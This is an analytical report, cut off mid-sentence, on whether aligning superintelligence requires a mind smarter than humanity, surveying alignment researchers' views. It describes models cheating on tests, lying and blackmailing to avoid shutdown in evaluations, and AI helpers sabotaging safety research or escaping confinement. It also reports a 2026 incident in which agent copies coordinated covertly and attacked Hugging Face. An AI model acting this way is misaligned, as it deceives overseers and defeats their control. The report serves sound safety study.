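# If Aligning AI Needs More Than Human Intelligence: What the World Would Look Like and How Strategy Would Change

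## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to have the goals and motives its makers intend, so that it does not act against them even when it could. This is separate from making AI capable, since a system can be very good at reaching its goals and still have the wrong ones. Researchers worry most about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. No such system exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one.

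The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, reduces the worry to two claims. Superintelligent agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently and against its will, and they might be motivated to do it. He asks his listeners to keep the claims separate. Someone who finds it far-fetched that AIs will become that powerful can still accept that, if they did, everything would depend on their motives, which are what alignment works on.

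This report considers the hypothesis that superintelligence can be aligned, but that finding out how takes more capability than all of civilisation has, even with narrow AI. Most plans for aligning superintelligence assume instead that people can find out how, perhaps with help from limited AI tools. If the hypothesis is true, people would need a more capable mind, and the most likely source of one is advanced AI, which nobody yet knows how to align.

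Narrow AI here means AI that is strong in a limited field, such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures, but has no general ability to plan and act. AlphaGo Zero, for example, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human, according to *The Problem* (2024). That paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. MIRI uses this example to show that AI progress has no ceiling at human level. But AlphaGo Zero was also harmless, because it could only play Go.

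The chatbots and coding agents that companies now sell are different because they plan and act across many fields, though unevenly. MIRI similarly expects weak AIs to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. In the hypothesis, such general systems count as possible helpers, not as part of civilisation's toolkit. If every future AI counted as one of humanity's tools, humanity's capability would have no upper limit and the hypothesis would be false by definition.

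### What would count as a solution

How much capability a solution takes depends on what counts as a solution. The opening essay of Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* sets a fairly modest standard built on two goals. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. Losing Safety counts as failure. Solving the problem requires securing both goals, building superintelligent agents, and becoming able to draw out their main useful abilities safely.

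People can avoid or handle the problem without either failing or solving it. They avoid it by not building superintelligent agents at all, which is the present situation. They handle it if they build the agents and keep control, but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematics research. Either course might still deliver Benefits if some other kind of thinking can do the remaining work, and Carlsmith suggests AI that is only somewhat better than human, or enhanced human minds. Otherwise, the result is what he calls "costly non-failure", which he would accept if he had to. The hypothesis concerns only solving the problem, so avoiding it remains an option even if the hypothesis is true.

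Stricter standards are easy to come by, and Carlsmith sets five of them aside:

- Safety at all scales: being able to go on safely to the most powerful agents that anyone could ever build.
- Fully competitive safety: doing so at so little extra cost that a careful builder keeps pace with the most reckless one.
- Permanent safety: never losing control afterwards.
- Near-term safety: not losing control in the first few decades.
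- Complete alignment: building AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is at the other extreme. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He sets this standard because he thinks practically all the difficulty is in making extinction any less than certain.

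How controversial the hypothesis is depends on the choice of standard. Carlsmith already believes something close to it about the most powerful agents possible. He thinks people should not try to work out now how to make those agents safe, and that the best bet is to get help from a first, "minimal" superintelligence. He adds that if this superintelligence tried its hardest and reported that it could find no safe way to go further, humans would hardly have done better. So it is not very radical to think that safety at all scales needs better minds than ours. The claim worth arguing about is that civilisation with narrow AI could not meet even the modest standard for the first superintelligence.

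### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a graph that many people in the field use as shorthand for how hard alignment might be. Its five labelled marks are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP, and impossible. P vs NP is an open question in mathematics, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

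Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, reproduces the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He writes that if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that researchers can easily detect, its difficulty is somewhere around trivial or steam engine, and he expects researchers to manage it. But he thinks Apollo is still very possible, and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule it out. He is somewhat sceptical of P vs NP, though he allows that alignment could come close to it.

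His main reason is that it is hard to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. When a person can read a transcript and see whether something went wrong, they can fix the fault and try again. A smarter system may do things too complex to follow, with flaws too subtle to catch, which leaves the overseer without ground truth. Hubinger does not think that current models have put anyone in that position. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, agrees in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models "aren't really superhuman yet". The good behaviour of present systems is therefore weak evidence about which half of Olah's scale is right.

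*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, tries to quantify the marks by estimating the labour behind each. Most of the figures came from language models, and estimates from different models differed by large factors, so the figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

| Undertaking | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
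| Rocketry, from the first theory to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P vs NP, in the 55 years so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| P vs NP, guess at the total | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| AI alignment and safety, in the 25 years so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

P vs NP is the odd entry in the table. On these numbers, it needs about as much labour as making steam engines safe, and roughly a hundredth of what Apollo took. This leads to the essay's most useful observation, that beyond Apollo the scale measures how far a problem depends on a new way of thinking rather than how much work it takes. A government cannot simply buy a new way of thinking with money and staff.

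If the hypothesis is true, alignment belongs on this last stretch, between P vs NP and impossible. It is not impossible, because a solution exists. (Claimed proofs that none exists are a separate matter.) But it is harder than P vs NP as mathematicians usually picture that problem, because they hope a human will one day have the decisive idea, and no human or team will have the one that alignment needs.

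*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expects safety to come from many imperfect layers of defence, and denies that it depends on one brilliant insight that an AI scientist must discover. *How hard a problem is alignment* leans towards the same view, comparing AI safety with nuclear or air safety, where engineers fix one flaw after another. But it concedes that some vital kind of precaution might still need a paradigm shift, most obviously in controlling things much smarter than us.

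Investigators make aircraft safer by examining the wreckage of each crash to find out what went wrong. The comparison with air safety is a good one as long as people can also find out what went wrong when an AI system fails. Hubinger worries that with a smarter system, nobody can reliably tell that anything has gone wrong. So the disagreement is largely about whether people could test the layers against the kind of system they are supposed to contain. If they could, alignment is a large but ordinary engineering job, and the hypothesis is probably false.

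### Good and Vinge

The idea that people might need a machine to tell them how to control it is older than alignment research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any man at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first such machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

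A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the passage almost always drop this proviso. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that the survival of man depends on building the machine early.

The proviso contains most of the hypothesis and its central difficulty. Good has the machine explain how to control it, but a machine docile enough to explain this honestly is already under control to some extent, and Good does not explain there where that initial docility comes from. Good had come closer to that question in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), which said that whether the outcome was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. People now call this alignment, and the natural reading is that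 humans would have to do it.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good, including his proviso, but was not reassured by it. He thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also pointed to another route, intelligence amplification, which means making people smarter through networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He guessed that this would be much easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved.

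Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, but he admits he could not convince himself. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and they would keep the evolved habit of treating competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might lack. His route matters to the hypothesis because it shows that the better mind need not be an AI, though he did not propose it as a way to solve alignment.

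### C, T and D

Three quantities make the hypothesis exact. They do not come from the literature, and they are cruder than the things they stand for.

- C is civilisation's capability: the best alignment research that all of humanity, well organised and using narrow AI, could do.
- T is the required capability: the least research capability with which alignment can be solved, where solving has Carlsmith's modest sense.
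- D is the danger level: the capability at which a misaligned AI could no longer be stopped or corrected.

The words "well organised" make C generous. It marks what humanity could do at its best, so a failure through haste or neglect would not show that the hypothesis is true. The quantities can also move. Better narrow tools raise C, tighter security raises D, and a more lenient standard of success lowers T. They can stand in four orders that matter:

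- T is no higher than C. People can solve alignment themselves. They may still botch it, but they don't need a better mind.
- T is above C and below D. Civilisation cannot find the solution, but a helper can be clever enough to find it while people are still able to stop and correct the helper.
- T is above both C and D. Any AI clever enough to find the solution is already beyond correction if its motives are wrong. The helper is dangerous before it is useful.
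- There is no T. However capable a mind is, it will not solve alignment, because there is nothing to find.

The hypothesis is true if T exists and is above C. Whether the situation is hopeful or desperate also depends on D.

Take C = 100 and T = 130, and suppose first that D = 150. An AI helper at 140 can solve the problem, and if its motives turn out to be bad, its makers can still notice, shut it down and try again. The safe range is 130 to 150, and the makers need to build a system within it and know that they have done so. A system at 155 would be a disaster if it were misaligned.

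If D is 120 instead and everything else stays the same, a helper at 110 is correctable and better at alignment research than all of civilisation, but it cannot solve the problem. At 125 it still cannot solve it and can no longer be corrected. At 130 it can solve the problem, but people could not recover if it deliberately produced something else. Disaster is not certain, because D is a threshold for misaligned systems. The helper might be well aligned, through luck or through training methods that work for reasons nobody fully understands, but everything would depend on that. Bootstrapping means using each generation of AI to align the next, and the question is whether the correctable helper at 110 could help its makers reach 130 safely this way.

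*How hard a problem is alignment* says that alignment would face a trap of this kind, "a severe chicken-and-egg problem", if controlling a superintelligence took methods cleverer than people can devise. Its author doubts that it does, arguing that whatever motivates a mind need not be more complicated than that mind can understand. If that is right, T may be lower than the system's intelligence would suggest.

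The numbers have no units. In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger suggests that AI capability grows exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. A reader who had worked on an index of AI capabilities replies that one could just as well define capability as the logarithm of that measure and find steady growth with no widening gap. This disagreement doesn't affect the four cases, because they depend only on the order of C, T and D, and any rescaling that keeps the order leaves them unchanged. It does matter when judging whether a developer who aims for 140 is likely to reach 155 by accident.

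A worse flaw is that a single number combines two skills that a system could have in different amounts. T is a level of skill at alignment research, while D is a level of skill at escaping correction through deception, hacking, persuasion or other means. If each skill has its own score, with T still 130 for research and D still 120 for escape, a system with 135 in research and 90 in escape is both useful and correctable, which was impossible on a single scale. But a system with 90 in research and 125 in escape is dangerous long before it is useful. D could even be lower than C, because escaping does not require being better at research than humanity.

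The two skills may be hard to separate, though how hard is an empirical question. Alignment research studies how training shapes an AI's motives and how overseers catch bad ones, and this knowledge would be useful to a misaligned AI. Hubinger adds, in the same discussion, that a misaligned model can be an existential threat without being able to take over the world. If people use it to do safety research, it can sabotage the research, and if they use it to design its successor, it can align the successor to itself. Some sabotage would take very little thought, such as flipping the sign on a few experimental results. So D may be lower for a helper that works on alignment than for an equally clever system that works on batteries.

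Confining the helper is not an easy solution. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his keepers and has years of his own time to compose "helpful advice" that would also set him free. The keepers cannot simply ignore the helper's advice, because they have a helper in order to get advice.

### A better mind, or only more time

"Smarter than humans" can mean several things, and the hypothesis depends on which one is meant. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three, which Katja Grace sets out in her reading guide, *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

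Speed alone would greatly increase how much work a mind could do. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's figures for an emulation, a human brain copied into software. An emulation running ten thousand times faster than the original brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. If alignment needs only two thousand years of ordinary good research, a speed superintelligence could finish it in two days, and civilisation could also finish it, given two thousand years. Such a problem needs more time rather than a better mind, so with no deadline its T is below C.

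If someone is going to build a superintelligence within ten years, alignment research that would take two thousand years is as far out of reach as research that nobody could ever do. It is easy to confuse a lack of time with a lack of ability when discussing strategy, but they call for different remedies. Delay gives people more time, but it makes up for a lack of ability only if people use it to become more able. Large numbers of fast, human-level AIs would also help with the lack of time. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes a data centre full of near-geniuses doing millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years. That would be enough for a problem the size of the Apollo program, but it might not help at all if the solution depends on an idea that no human-like mind can have.

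Vinge called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. Presumably it wouldn't. Humans differ from dogs in that a patient person with enough paper can carry out any computation step by step, so in principle a better mind is only a faster one. But this is of little practical use, because a clerk who spends a million years working through a superintelligence's reasoning has run the program without understanding it. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore about the quality of thinking and what people can do in practice.

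Bostrom also thinks that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". Civilisation is a kind of collective intelligence, and by building or breeding better minds it might reach a solution that it could never find directly. This is compatible with the hypothesis, but it means that civilisation would have to make the better minds before it could solve alignment.

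The remaining distinction is between beating one human and beating all of them. Good's ultraintelligent machine had only to surpass any single man, however clever. The hypothesis requires more, and how much more depends on the task. Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than existing human groups, although AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says corporations come closest to it. On some tasks, even a very large group may be no better than its best member. Carlsmith, borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, says that if Microsoft or Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its strongest player. In Grace's example, one person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one.

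According to Bostrom, groups do best at problems that split into parts people can work on in parallel and check separately. If alignment is such a problem, C is enormous, and an AI could be much better than every individual researcher yet far below C. If alignment is hard to split, C is not much higher than the best living researcher, and a helper only modestly better than that person would exceed civilisation. That would make the hypothesis easier to satisfy but also less frightening, because a T just above the best human leaves more room for D to be higher than T.

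## Why civilisation with narrow AI might fall short

The case for the hypothesis needs three premises:

1. Some problems need a better mind, and more people or more time will not solve them.
2. Aligning a mind far more capable than any human is such a problem.
3. Narrow AI does not raise civilisation's capability enough to make up the difference.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but each premise has defenders and critics. Someone who gives the first premise a 70% chance, and each later premise a 70% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 34% chance. The argument also requires that a solution exists, and several authors claim to have shown that none does.

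### Problems that need a better mind

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the first premise. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. A machine might think faster or remember more, but he considers these hardware differences that people can make up for with better tools. He regards the belief that humans cannot explain some parts of the world as a kind of belief in the supernatural.

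The history of science gives him some support. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before a human proved it. But this history is weaker evidence than it looks, because until recently there was no other kind of mind to solve the problems that people could not.

The usual reply is that universality describes what a person could do with unlimited memory and time. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) estimates that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. They get round this by packing many details into one idea, as an experienced chess player sees a pawn structure where a beginner sees eight pawns. This works only if the single idea preserves what matters in the details. If a problem has thirty parts, and each changes how every other part behaves, a person with a notebook could check all 435 pairs one by one and still miss a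 pattern that is visible only when the pairs are seen together.

Civilisation can prove a theorem that hardly anyone understands in full, provided the proof can be split into pieces. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof fills more than ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors, and very few people have ever understood all of it. Specialists have since spent decades writing a shorter version, partly for fear that the understanding would die with those who had it.

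An idea that must combine several specialities is harder to divide among people. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones found that American inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. If alignment needs one insight that draws on ten fields, a single person becomes less likely to know all ten as the fields grow.

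A chess game in 1999 came close to testing how much a large number of people can achieve together. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. He won after 62 moves. The crowd played much better than most of its members could have alone. This was largely because many of them followed the analysis of a few strong young players, so another 50,000 voters would probably have made little difference.

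Even if Deutsch is right in principle, the first premise could still hold in practice. He proposes to fix weak hardware by adding more of it. A notebook or a search engine counts towards civilisation's capability, but a brain implant that lets someone hold forty ideas at once creates an enhanced human, which is one form of the better mind that the hypothesis says people would need.

### Failures that appear late

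The best-known argument that alignment is such a problem is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Builders have to train and test AI where mistakes are survivable, so they learn from weaker systems than the ones they worry about. But some problems do not appear in weaker systems. For example, an AI will not behave well just to deceive its overseers until it understands that it has overseers and what they are looking for. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky suggests guessing that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems. If so, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after the AI has begun to deceive.

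Some alignment problems may appear only in the first dangerous system, and developers who get that system wrong won't be able to try again. An AI has no reason to seriously consider overpowering its makers until it could succeed. Researchers can try to produce such problems earlier in the laboratory, but Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find fixes that still work on the stronger system. A sharp jump in capability could also break many safeguards at once.

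Yet Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that ordinary human science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects the textbook's ideas to be simple, like the switch from sigmoid to ReLU that made neural networks much easier to train. For decades, most networks passed signals through the sigmoid, a complicated curve, while ReLU just replaces negative numbers with zero.

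Yudkowsky's argument is about missing retries, and it takes a further step to conclude that a better mind is needed. Trial and error is a substitute for foresight, so the fewer prototypes an engineer can crash, the more they have to know beforehand about what will go wrong. Yudkowsky also expects much smarter minds to learn more from less evidence. If both points are right, the required capability T depends on how many tries people get. T may be below C with unlimited tries, and could be far above it with only one.

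Engineers have a mixed record with first attempts. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that yielded fifteen megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would stay inert under bombardment by fast neutrons. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly the first time, even though it had 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission and flew too far away for anyone to repair it. But its engineers knew the physics of cold and vacuum, and they could test the parts in chambers that reproduced both. An AI system, unlike a telescope, could also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

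### Learning from small failures

Many researchers now expect to get plenty of tries at aligning AI, and Leike argues for this view in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was getting nervous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. His team came to rely on a measure in which one AI agent tempts a model to misbehave and another AI judges the result. Newer models did much better on this measure over the rest of the year, and fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one family of misbehaviour to essentially zero.

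Leike calls the measure very imperfect, partly because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. His team found and removed a set of training data that had caused much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5. The model became less aware of tests and less misaligned, which suggests that its good behaviour did not depend mainly on knowing it was being tested.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which he wrote as agarriga, describes a test in which a trading agent under pressure from its managers acts on inside information and covers it up. He reads this as a subordinate guessing what its bosses want. In support, he cites a result in which instructions strongly discouraging the bad behaviour cut it to nearly 0%, and instructions encouraging it raised it to nearly 100%. He also cites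 an experiment in which the rate of lying fell from 25% to 5% when researchers trained a model against a detector that looked for lies in its internal activity.

The biggest objection he sees is that present models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to conceal takeover plans when they reason in writing, and that nobody had seen such plans in that reasoning. He also does not expect a single test where failure would be fatal. Transformer reports that he thinks new models cost too much, improve too slowly during training and advance too little on previous models for any of them to gain a decisive advantage.

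This is good evidence about systems whose work people can still read. Leike says that once people cannot follow what a model is doing, improving it will be like raising a score they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers. It made little progress and does not really know why. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human level. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects problems especially when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it could then do a wider range of things. These are informed guesses, as nobody has data on such systems yet.

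### Aeroplanes and captives

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker denies that alignment poses a deep problem. He is criticising *AI 2040*, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI to research alignment before continuing. He thinks researchers will find nothing deep without working with the systems themselves. He compares alignment to aviation, which has no grand theory of why planes crash. When metal fatigue causes a crash, regulators order inspections. If someone invents flying saucers, engineers will make them safer by the same methods, but until then there is nothing to study. He also asks how training an AI not to kill everyone is so different from training it to write code.

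If he is right, alignment never requires an idea that humans couldn't come up with, and the second premise is false. One reader objects that when people train a very capable system to behave, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or just taught it what they expect to see. Another says that both sides infer what future AI will be like from current AI, and disagree mainly about whether current AI is aligned.

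Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered in September 2026 with a story in which Decker falls into Hell, where slow, rather stupid demons enslave him. They beat him when he makes a mistake and beat him harder when he tries to escape, until he does neither. Then he learns that they plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give them superhuman strength. He asks how they will prevent a revolt. The demons reply that beatings have worked so far, and that they will deal with new problems as they come up.

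The captive obeys because he is weak, so the demons cannot infer from his obedience what he will do when he is strong. But he arrived in Hell already wanting to be free, whereas an AI gets whatever motives it has from its training. The story therefore shows that patching faults as they appear would not reveal hidden goals if AIs had them, but not that AIs do have them. Alexander goes on to ask whether AIs are more like aeroplanes or people.

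His main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running many copies of an experimental model on a test of hacking skill. Each copy was meant to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 copies had exchanged messages on a shared board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the copies were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Alexander adds that in June OpenAI had noticed and closed an earlier channel between the copies without working out what it was, and that the copies found a better one a month later.

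Decker can fairly point out that people survived this failure and learned from it. The agents were not attempting a takeover, and METR reconstructed much of what they had done. But closing the first channel did not remove whatever led the agents to look for it. The incident also weakens Garriga-Alonso's reassurance, because it shows that a large group of agents can coordinate for some time before their overseers understand what is happening.

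None of this shows that alignment needs more than human intelligence. An ordinary human immediately spots the demons' mistake and can see that patches may not be enough, though finding a better solution might take greater intelligence.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, makes a more general case for confidence. He separates unsolved problems that people have reason to expect to solve from those they don't. In 2016 nobody could build an electric car that went 600 kilometres on one charge, but battery designers only had to keep doing the kinds of things they were already doing. No such trend led towards fetching a live tyrannosaur from the past. Agar puts controlling AI in the first group. He argues that the first machines with goals of their own will be clumsy, and that people will notice when the goals are bad. For example, a computer meant to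 study cancer that instead decided to cause it would have to start recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Its makers could then correct it long before it or its successors became skilled enough to succeed.

Some of this argument is dated. Agar expected programmers to rewrite the offending lines of code, but a modern neural network's motives are spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote. The comparison with batteries also relies on a record of past improvement, and alignment's record covers only systems that people can still oversee. Agar accepts that a seemingly straightforward solution could prove too complex for human intellects. He thinks this unlikely, and the gradual path he describes gives some reason to agree, as long as bad motives become apparent while an AI is still clumsy.

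### The philosophical part

Some of the work may be philosophical. An AI acting for people in strange new situations may need to know what their values imply there, or how to act when moral theories conflict. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he warns that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of the future's potential value. Nobody can define a good philosophical argument as exactly as logicians can define a valid proof.

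Dai described three options in an earlier post, *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013). The builders could solve the philosophical problems themselves and give the AI the answers. They could have the AI consult human philosophers, without anyone understanding how philosophers reach their conclusions. Or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Philosophy has progressed slowly for more than two thousand years, so there is reason to doubt that people will manage the first or third option soon, and the second leaves the AI dependent on human philosophers.

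Slow progress in philosophy is weak evidence for the hypothesis, though. There are not many philosophers, and a few thousand more might get further. Some of their disputes may also have no right answer, in which case a superintelligence would not find one either. The hypothesis gains support only from questions whose answers better minds could reach and humans could not.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* proposes a way to hand such questions over, called "indirect normativity". The builders specify a process for working out the right values, rather than the values themselves, and leave the machine to carry it out. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Bostrom argues that builders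 should defer to a superintelligence where they can, because it would be better placed than they are to judge hard questions. A builder with no idea how much insect suffering matters could ask for the answer that people would reach after long reflection.

This makes the task much smaller, but the builders still have to answer philosophical questions about whose wishes count and what sort of reflection improves them. Different answers could lead to very different futures. The builders also have to give the machine the goal of carrying out the process they intended. *AGI Ruin* calls this approach unworkable on a first try because the target is too strange and complicated to teach. Yudkowsky thinks slightly better of building an AI that accepts correction, but he reports that MIRI could not work out a consistent design for one that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched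 off.

Carlsmith's modest standard requires a first superintelligence to do useful work without seizing power, but not to share humanity's ideal values. This makes the philosophical argument much weaker. The remaining difficulty is mostly in giving a very capable system any motive its makers intended, and in knowing that they have succeeded.

### What narrow tools add

Narrow AI has already expanded what civilisation can do. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods, largely solving a fifty-year-old problem. It had about 170,000 known structures to learn from and a clear way to measure its errors. A narrow AI built to work on alignment would have no examples of aligned superintelligence to learn from. But Leike thinks researchers can measure progress in several areas, such as how well audits uncover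 hidden faults, and narrow tools could help a lot there.

Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a formal proof, which can give more certainty than testing can. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines, for a program of about 8,700. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce the work this takes.

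*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using proofs of this kind for advanced AI. The plan needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. A superhuman prover would supply the verifier, and AI could help with the model, but people would still have to define "safe". If they leave out a kind of harm, a valid proof won't protect anyone from it.

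Interpretability tools let researchers look for meaning in a network's internal activity. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether access to a model's internals helps reveal a hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to it failed.

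So the tools do add something. But humans had invented the hidden objective and could describe it in a sentence, whereas Yudkowsky expects much of what goes on inside a powerful AI to have no good translation into human concepts. He also warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The lie detector that Garriga-Alonso cites did not fail in this way, which is encouraging, though the model was not superhuman. *AGI Ruin* also points out that learning that one system is plotting against people does not tell them how to build one that isn't.

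These tools mostly lack the ability to decide which question to ask. If solving alignment requires a new way of thinking, a machine that answers precise questions leaves the hardest part to people. But tools have led people to new ways of thinking before. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulated weather forecast from a number rounded to three decimal places, and got completely different weather. The result showed him the phenomenon now called chaos, even though the computer understood nothing. A good enough tool for looking inside neural networks might similarly lead people to a new way of thinking about alignment.

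### Could the tool stay narrow?

MIRI does not think people could solve alignment by building a narrow AI that works only on that problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares come close to stating the hypothesis. According to the passages quoted in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, they think that solving alignment would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses. They also think such an AI would be too dangerous to trust. In the terms used here, they put T above both C and D.

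According to the book's online resources, quoted in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, solving alignment requires understanding far more about how intelligence works and how to build it, and people have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. On this view, an AI that could solve alignment would also be capable of strategy and deception. *AGI Ruin* illustrates the general point with driving. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. MIRI also expects strong AIs to fall well outside the human range, which would make it hard to aim for an AI only slightly better than civilisation.

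Critics find MIRI's case too confident. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* doubts that MIRI's framing of the problem can show how much progress people have made or what insights they still need. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but argues that MIRI's case does not justify Yudkowsky's near certainty.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out the most developed alternative. He expects AI to grow as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops. One service translates, another designs chips, and others help develop new AI services. Together they could reach superintelligent performance in every field, including AI research, without any single agent that has its own long-term goals.

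Drexler separates how much a system knows from what it is trying to do. A good translator needs to know about chemistry, law and family quarrels, because people write about all of these, but its task is still to turn one text into another. Similarly, an alignment tool could know a great deal about minds and deception and still only answer the question it is given. This is a serious answer to the example of the cars, because although a skill may well extend from red cars to blue ones, being able to drive does not give a system goals of its own.

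It is less clear that alignment research consists only of bounded tasks. Proving a lemma and searching a network for signs of deception are bounded tasks. Deciding that everyone has framed the problem wrongly, and spending a year on a different approach, looks more like the work of an agent. People could do this part themselves and leave the bounded tasks to the services. Then C would be enormous for everything except choosing the direction, and the hypothesis would hold only if humans could not do that.

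In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems able to choose their own actions will outperform pure tools, because they can decide what to look up, which experiment to run and how to use their computing time. He also expects commercial pressure to favour them. Only the claim about performance bears on the hypothesis, since a well-organised humanity could decline to build agents despite the commercial pressure. If research at the necessary level depends on choosing one's own experiments, then a tool that could solve alignment would not be narrow.

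### Claims that no solution exists

Several authors have argued that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. The most precise of these arguments starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. It asks for a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. The modern version of the proof is short:

1. Suppose such a program exists, and call it Halt.
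2. Write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks Halt whether that program would stop when given its own text. If Halt answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If Halt answers no, Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. If Halt predicts that it will stop, it runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, it stops.

Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian, Antonio Fernández Anta and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this to safety:

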